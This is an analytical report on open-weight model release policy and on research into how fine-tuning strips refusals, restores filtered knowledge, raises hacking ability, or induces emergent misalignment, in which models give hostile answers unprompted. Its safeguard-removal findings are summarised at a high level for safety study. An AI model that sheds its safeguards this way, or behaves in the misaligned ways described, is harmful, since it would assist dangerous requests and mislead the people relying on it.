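There are two main compromises between publishing everything and withholding the best models indefinitely. One is to publish a model only if it passes safety tests, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve the criteria and check each release against them. This is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive, but the company still sets its own thresholds. Meta also published the model's weights before its full evaluation report was available.

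The other is a fixed delay, like the computer security practice of warning a software maker about a flaw before announcing it publicly. Defenders would use the model through a hosted service for some months before the weights came out. Because the period is fixed, neither the developer nor its opponents could drag it out.

The right length of delay depends on how quickly defences reach ordinary users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Finding the flaws first would not have been enough to protect those users. A delay of a few months might be enough for software that updates quickly, but it would help much less against a biological threat.

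Zuckerberg opposes routine delays because he thinks the United States could lose its lead over China by waiting even a month. He proposes giving the government access to unfinished models during training so it can prepare before release. Early access would help protect critical systems, but most defenders outside the government wouldn't have it.

Deep Cogito could delay its releases without breaking its promise, which sets no deadline. Safety tests would be harder to reconcile with the promise, because a test is useful only if the company is prepared to withhold a model that fails.

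### What the law requires

Neither of the main laws that apply to such a release in December 2026 bans it. The EU AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Deep Cogito probably used less than that for v2.1. Even if it counted as the provider, for an open-weight model of this size it would mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

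The EU AI Act's stricter duties generally begin at 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, a close relative of Cogito v2.1, took about 4 × 10²⁴. A superintelligence would almost certainly exceed the threshold, and its provider would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights would not exempt the provider from these duties. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this would do little about copies people had already downloaded. If Deep Cogito made only a modest modification to another company's model, most of these duties would stay with that company.

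California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than v2.1 used. A small developer above that threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Deep Cogito's revenue is probably far below that, so it could build an extremely capable model without having to meet the law's most demanding requirements. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

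## Whether safety properties survive fine-tuning

A safety test before release covers the model as its developer finished it. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, which means training the model further, usually on a small dataset. The test result then holds only if the tested property survives. That depends on what kind of property it is:

- A model may refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning removes refusals cheaply, and the model keeps nearly all its ability.
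- It may lack dangerous knowledge because its developer kept the material out of training. This lasts longer, though researchers dispute how much longer.
- It may have good general dispositions, such as honesty. Fine-tuning can damage these even when nobody intends it.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model gets its knowledge from pretraining. Refusal training uses far less data and mostly teaches the model when to decline. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, reports the view that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

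A model may be able to explain a dangerous procedure but have learned to refuse requests that look harmful. Further training only has to change that response, because the model can already explain the procedure. A small update is therefore enough, and it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

In an early demonstration in 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could suppress its refusals, and that fine-tuning it on ordinary harmless data could weaken them by accident.

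Recent models are no more resistant to tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a full, specific and convincing answer, and counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Tampering could push all 21 models above 0.74. In a smaller trial, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93, so its larger size did not protect it.

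Five of the 21 models had defences against tampering, which mostly failed. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and few harmful examples. Booster, for example, reduced one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore help against accidental damage, but a determined attacker could use more training and more harmful examples.

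Tse and colleagues point out that one person who strips the safeguards from a model can pass the result on to many others. "Uncensored" versions of many open models were already public by 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. After they trained it further, the model almost never refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on general benchmarks.

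The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on that one. The two were about level on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The hacking scores barely moved, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

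OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the modified model did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

This was a sound way to decide on a release, because it assumed that the refusals would fail. But the argument for publishing gpt-oss was that the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous without them, and that argument gets weaker as models improve. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 finished a full simulated network attack in government tests. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold.

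*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review from August, found no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach the subject to it, which should take much more work than removing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents.

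Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and those safeguards rarely last more than a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

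This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens came to about 0.06% of the original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get, since the harmless stand-in data they used and its test questions had cost their makers more than $200,000. Their filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

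Filtering only part of the training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

A paper from October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, disputes the *Deep Ignorance* result. The same model can be written as numbers in many equivalent ways, some of which respond more slowly to further training. The paper reports that rewriting the unfiltered model in one of these slower forms reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance with little computation. If so, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is missing, and an attacker might be able to speed it up by rewriting the model in a form that trains faster. This seriously challenges the claim about durability,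 but not the finding that the filtered models, as released, showed little knowledge of the subject.

The most striking new result comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They filtered medical text out of the training data, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. During pretraining they also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one:

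| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is only about twenty books' worth of text, and v2.1 has about 650 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed models ended up performing about as well on medical questions as models trained under a finer, word-by-word filter.

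Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model may get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, well before it can answer hard questions about medicine.

### Hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering should work best for precise facts that appear in few documents, but hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

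Moonshot tried filtering anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

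- 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3
- 81% for K3.1 Pro as released
- 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts

The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over K3. The released model fails twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version, but it is still far better at hacking than K3, which it replaced.

The cuts also came late in training. Moonshot says on its Kimi site that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Attackers also had an alternative, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot. The released model's score doesn't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

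A month later, another company, Cognition, showed how much additional training can add to an open model's abilities. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 from the open weights of Kimi K3 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, SWE-2.1 scored 27.3% and SWE-2 scored 12.1%, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). Moonshot's K3.1 scored 20.7%.

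Cognition attributes much of its progress to training for general intelligence and long tasks, and says this also improved the model's hacking. That may be right, but the training tasks included cybersecurity, so the result does not show that general training alone would have been enough. Still, the result shows that a company other than the original developer can take published weights and more than double an earlier model's hacking score. OpenAI's 2025 attempt to improve gpt-oss's hacking gained almost nothing, possibly because gpt-oss was a weaker starting point.

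Cognition put safeguards on SWE-2.1 to block the most dangerous uses. Nothing obliges the next company that trains Kimi K3 to do the same.

### Dispositions can change by accident

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws. The model then began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so seeing bad code does not fully explain it. The original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model usually behaved.

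*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Emergent misalignment differs from losing refusals because the model behaves badly without being asked to. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have found it across model families and sizes but still disagree about the cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the same fine-tuned model could behave much worse on some questions than on others, so a short safety test could easily miss the problem.

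One possible explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, learned in pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning brings it out. The persona paper has good evidence for this. Blocking a small set of internal patterns during fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding the same patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. A careful company might one day block these patterns when fine-tuning its own models, but an attacker could leave the block out.

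Filtering the training data does not seem to solve this problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed was not consistently harder to corrupt than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering can limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave, because a model needs no rare facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

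### What IDA could guarantee after release

A developer can avoid other companies' safety training, without having to remove it, by starting from a base model. Deep Cogito did this with v1 and its 671-billion-parameter models, so most of the refusal training by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek never carried over. This was also cheap, since the company's first eight models cost less than $440,000 each on average.

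Deep Cogito used the base models as their makers intended, so this is not a criticism of the company. But a developer that publishes a base model alongside its chat model gives everyone a version that has had little or no training to refuse. People can then avoid refusal training without tampering with the chat model.

Any refusals Deep Cogito has added are probably easy to remove, since Hossain and colleagues removed refusals from every Llama and Qwen model they tried. An independent safety test of a Cogito model would still be useful, but the result would apply only to the version tested.

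The same limit applies to IDA, which Deep Cogito calls an alignment strategy. Suppose IDA worked perfectly, and the company published a superhuman model that was honest, careful and willing to accept correction. Those dispositions would be in the weights, which anyone could then change, so they would be guaranteed only in the model as released. Someone could deliberately train them out, and a well-meaning business might weaken them by accident when fine-tuning the model on its own records.

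Such businesses are now Deep Cogito's customers. The company can at least test the models they train on its platform, but it can't test those that people train elsewhere after downloading the weights.

Alignment would still be well worth having, because most people will probably never modify the model. A few bad copies among many good ones may be tolerable with today's models, but a single altered copy of a superintelligence might do enormous harm, so the good behaviour of the rest would be less reassuring.

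A supporter of IDA could reply that the method might make alignment harder to remove. Each round trains the model to give the answers it reached after checking its own work, so an attacker might be unable to remove its good conduct without also damaging its abilities. Deep Cogito could test this by fine-tuning models from successive rounds on the same data and comparing how quickly each one changes. It has published no such test, and the evidence from other models is discouraging. The most durable results so far, though disputed, come from changes to pretraining, which Deep Cogito leaves to others.

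Deep Cogito could start from a base model whose training data someone else had filtered, but IDA might then undo some of the protection. Extra computation is unlikely to give a model obscure facts about a virus if those facts were missing from its training data, but it can improve the model's skills. An IDA loop that makes a model much better at programming would probably make it better at hacking too.

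### Research access and closed models

The freedom to retrain a model also helps safety researchers. Much of the evidence on tampering exists because they could download models and try to break them, and they can also try to repair them. In the financial advice experiment, adjusting the damaged model's internal activity cut its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21 and 24%, and made it score higher for honesty than the original model.

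This is a strong reason to publish models of moderate ability, which were enough for most of these experiments, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones. Results from small models may not carry over to a superintelligence, so some researchers would need to retrain the superintelligence itself. A developer could arrange that without giving everyone a copy.

Closed models can also lose their safety properties through fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and Hossain and colleagues point out that people can design training data to get past the company's checks. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything that a person with a downloaded model can do.

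A company that sells fine-tuning can test a modified model and shut it down, but a developer that has released its weights can't shut down other people's modified copies. A thief has to break in to get a closed model's weights, while a public release gives the weights to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them. The risk of theft is a good reason for closed developers to filter their training data too, since refusals would protect a stolen model no better than a published one.
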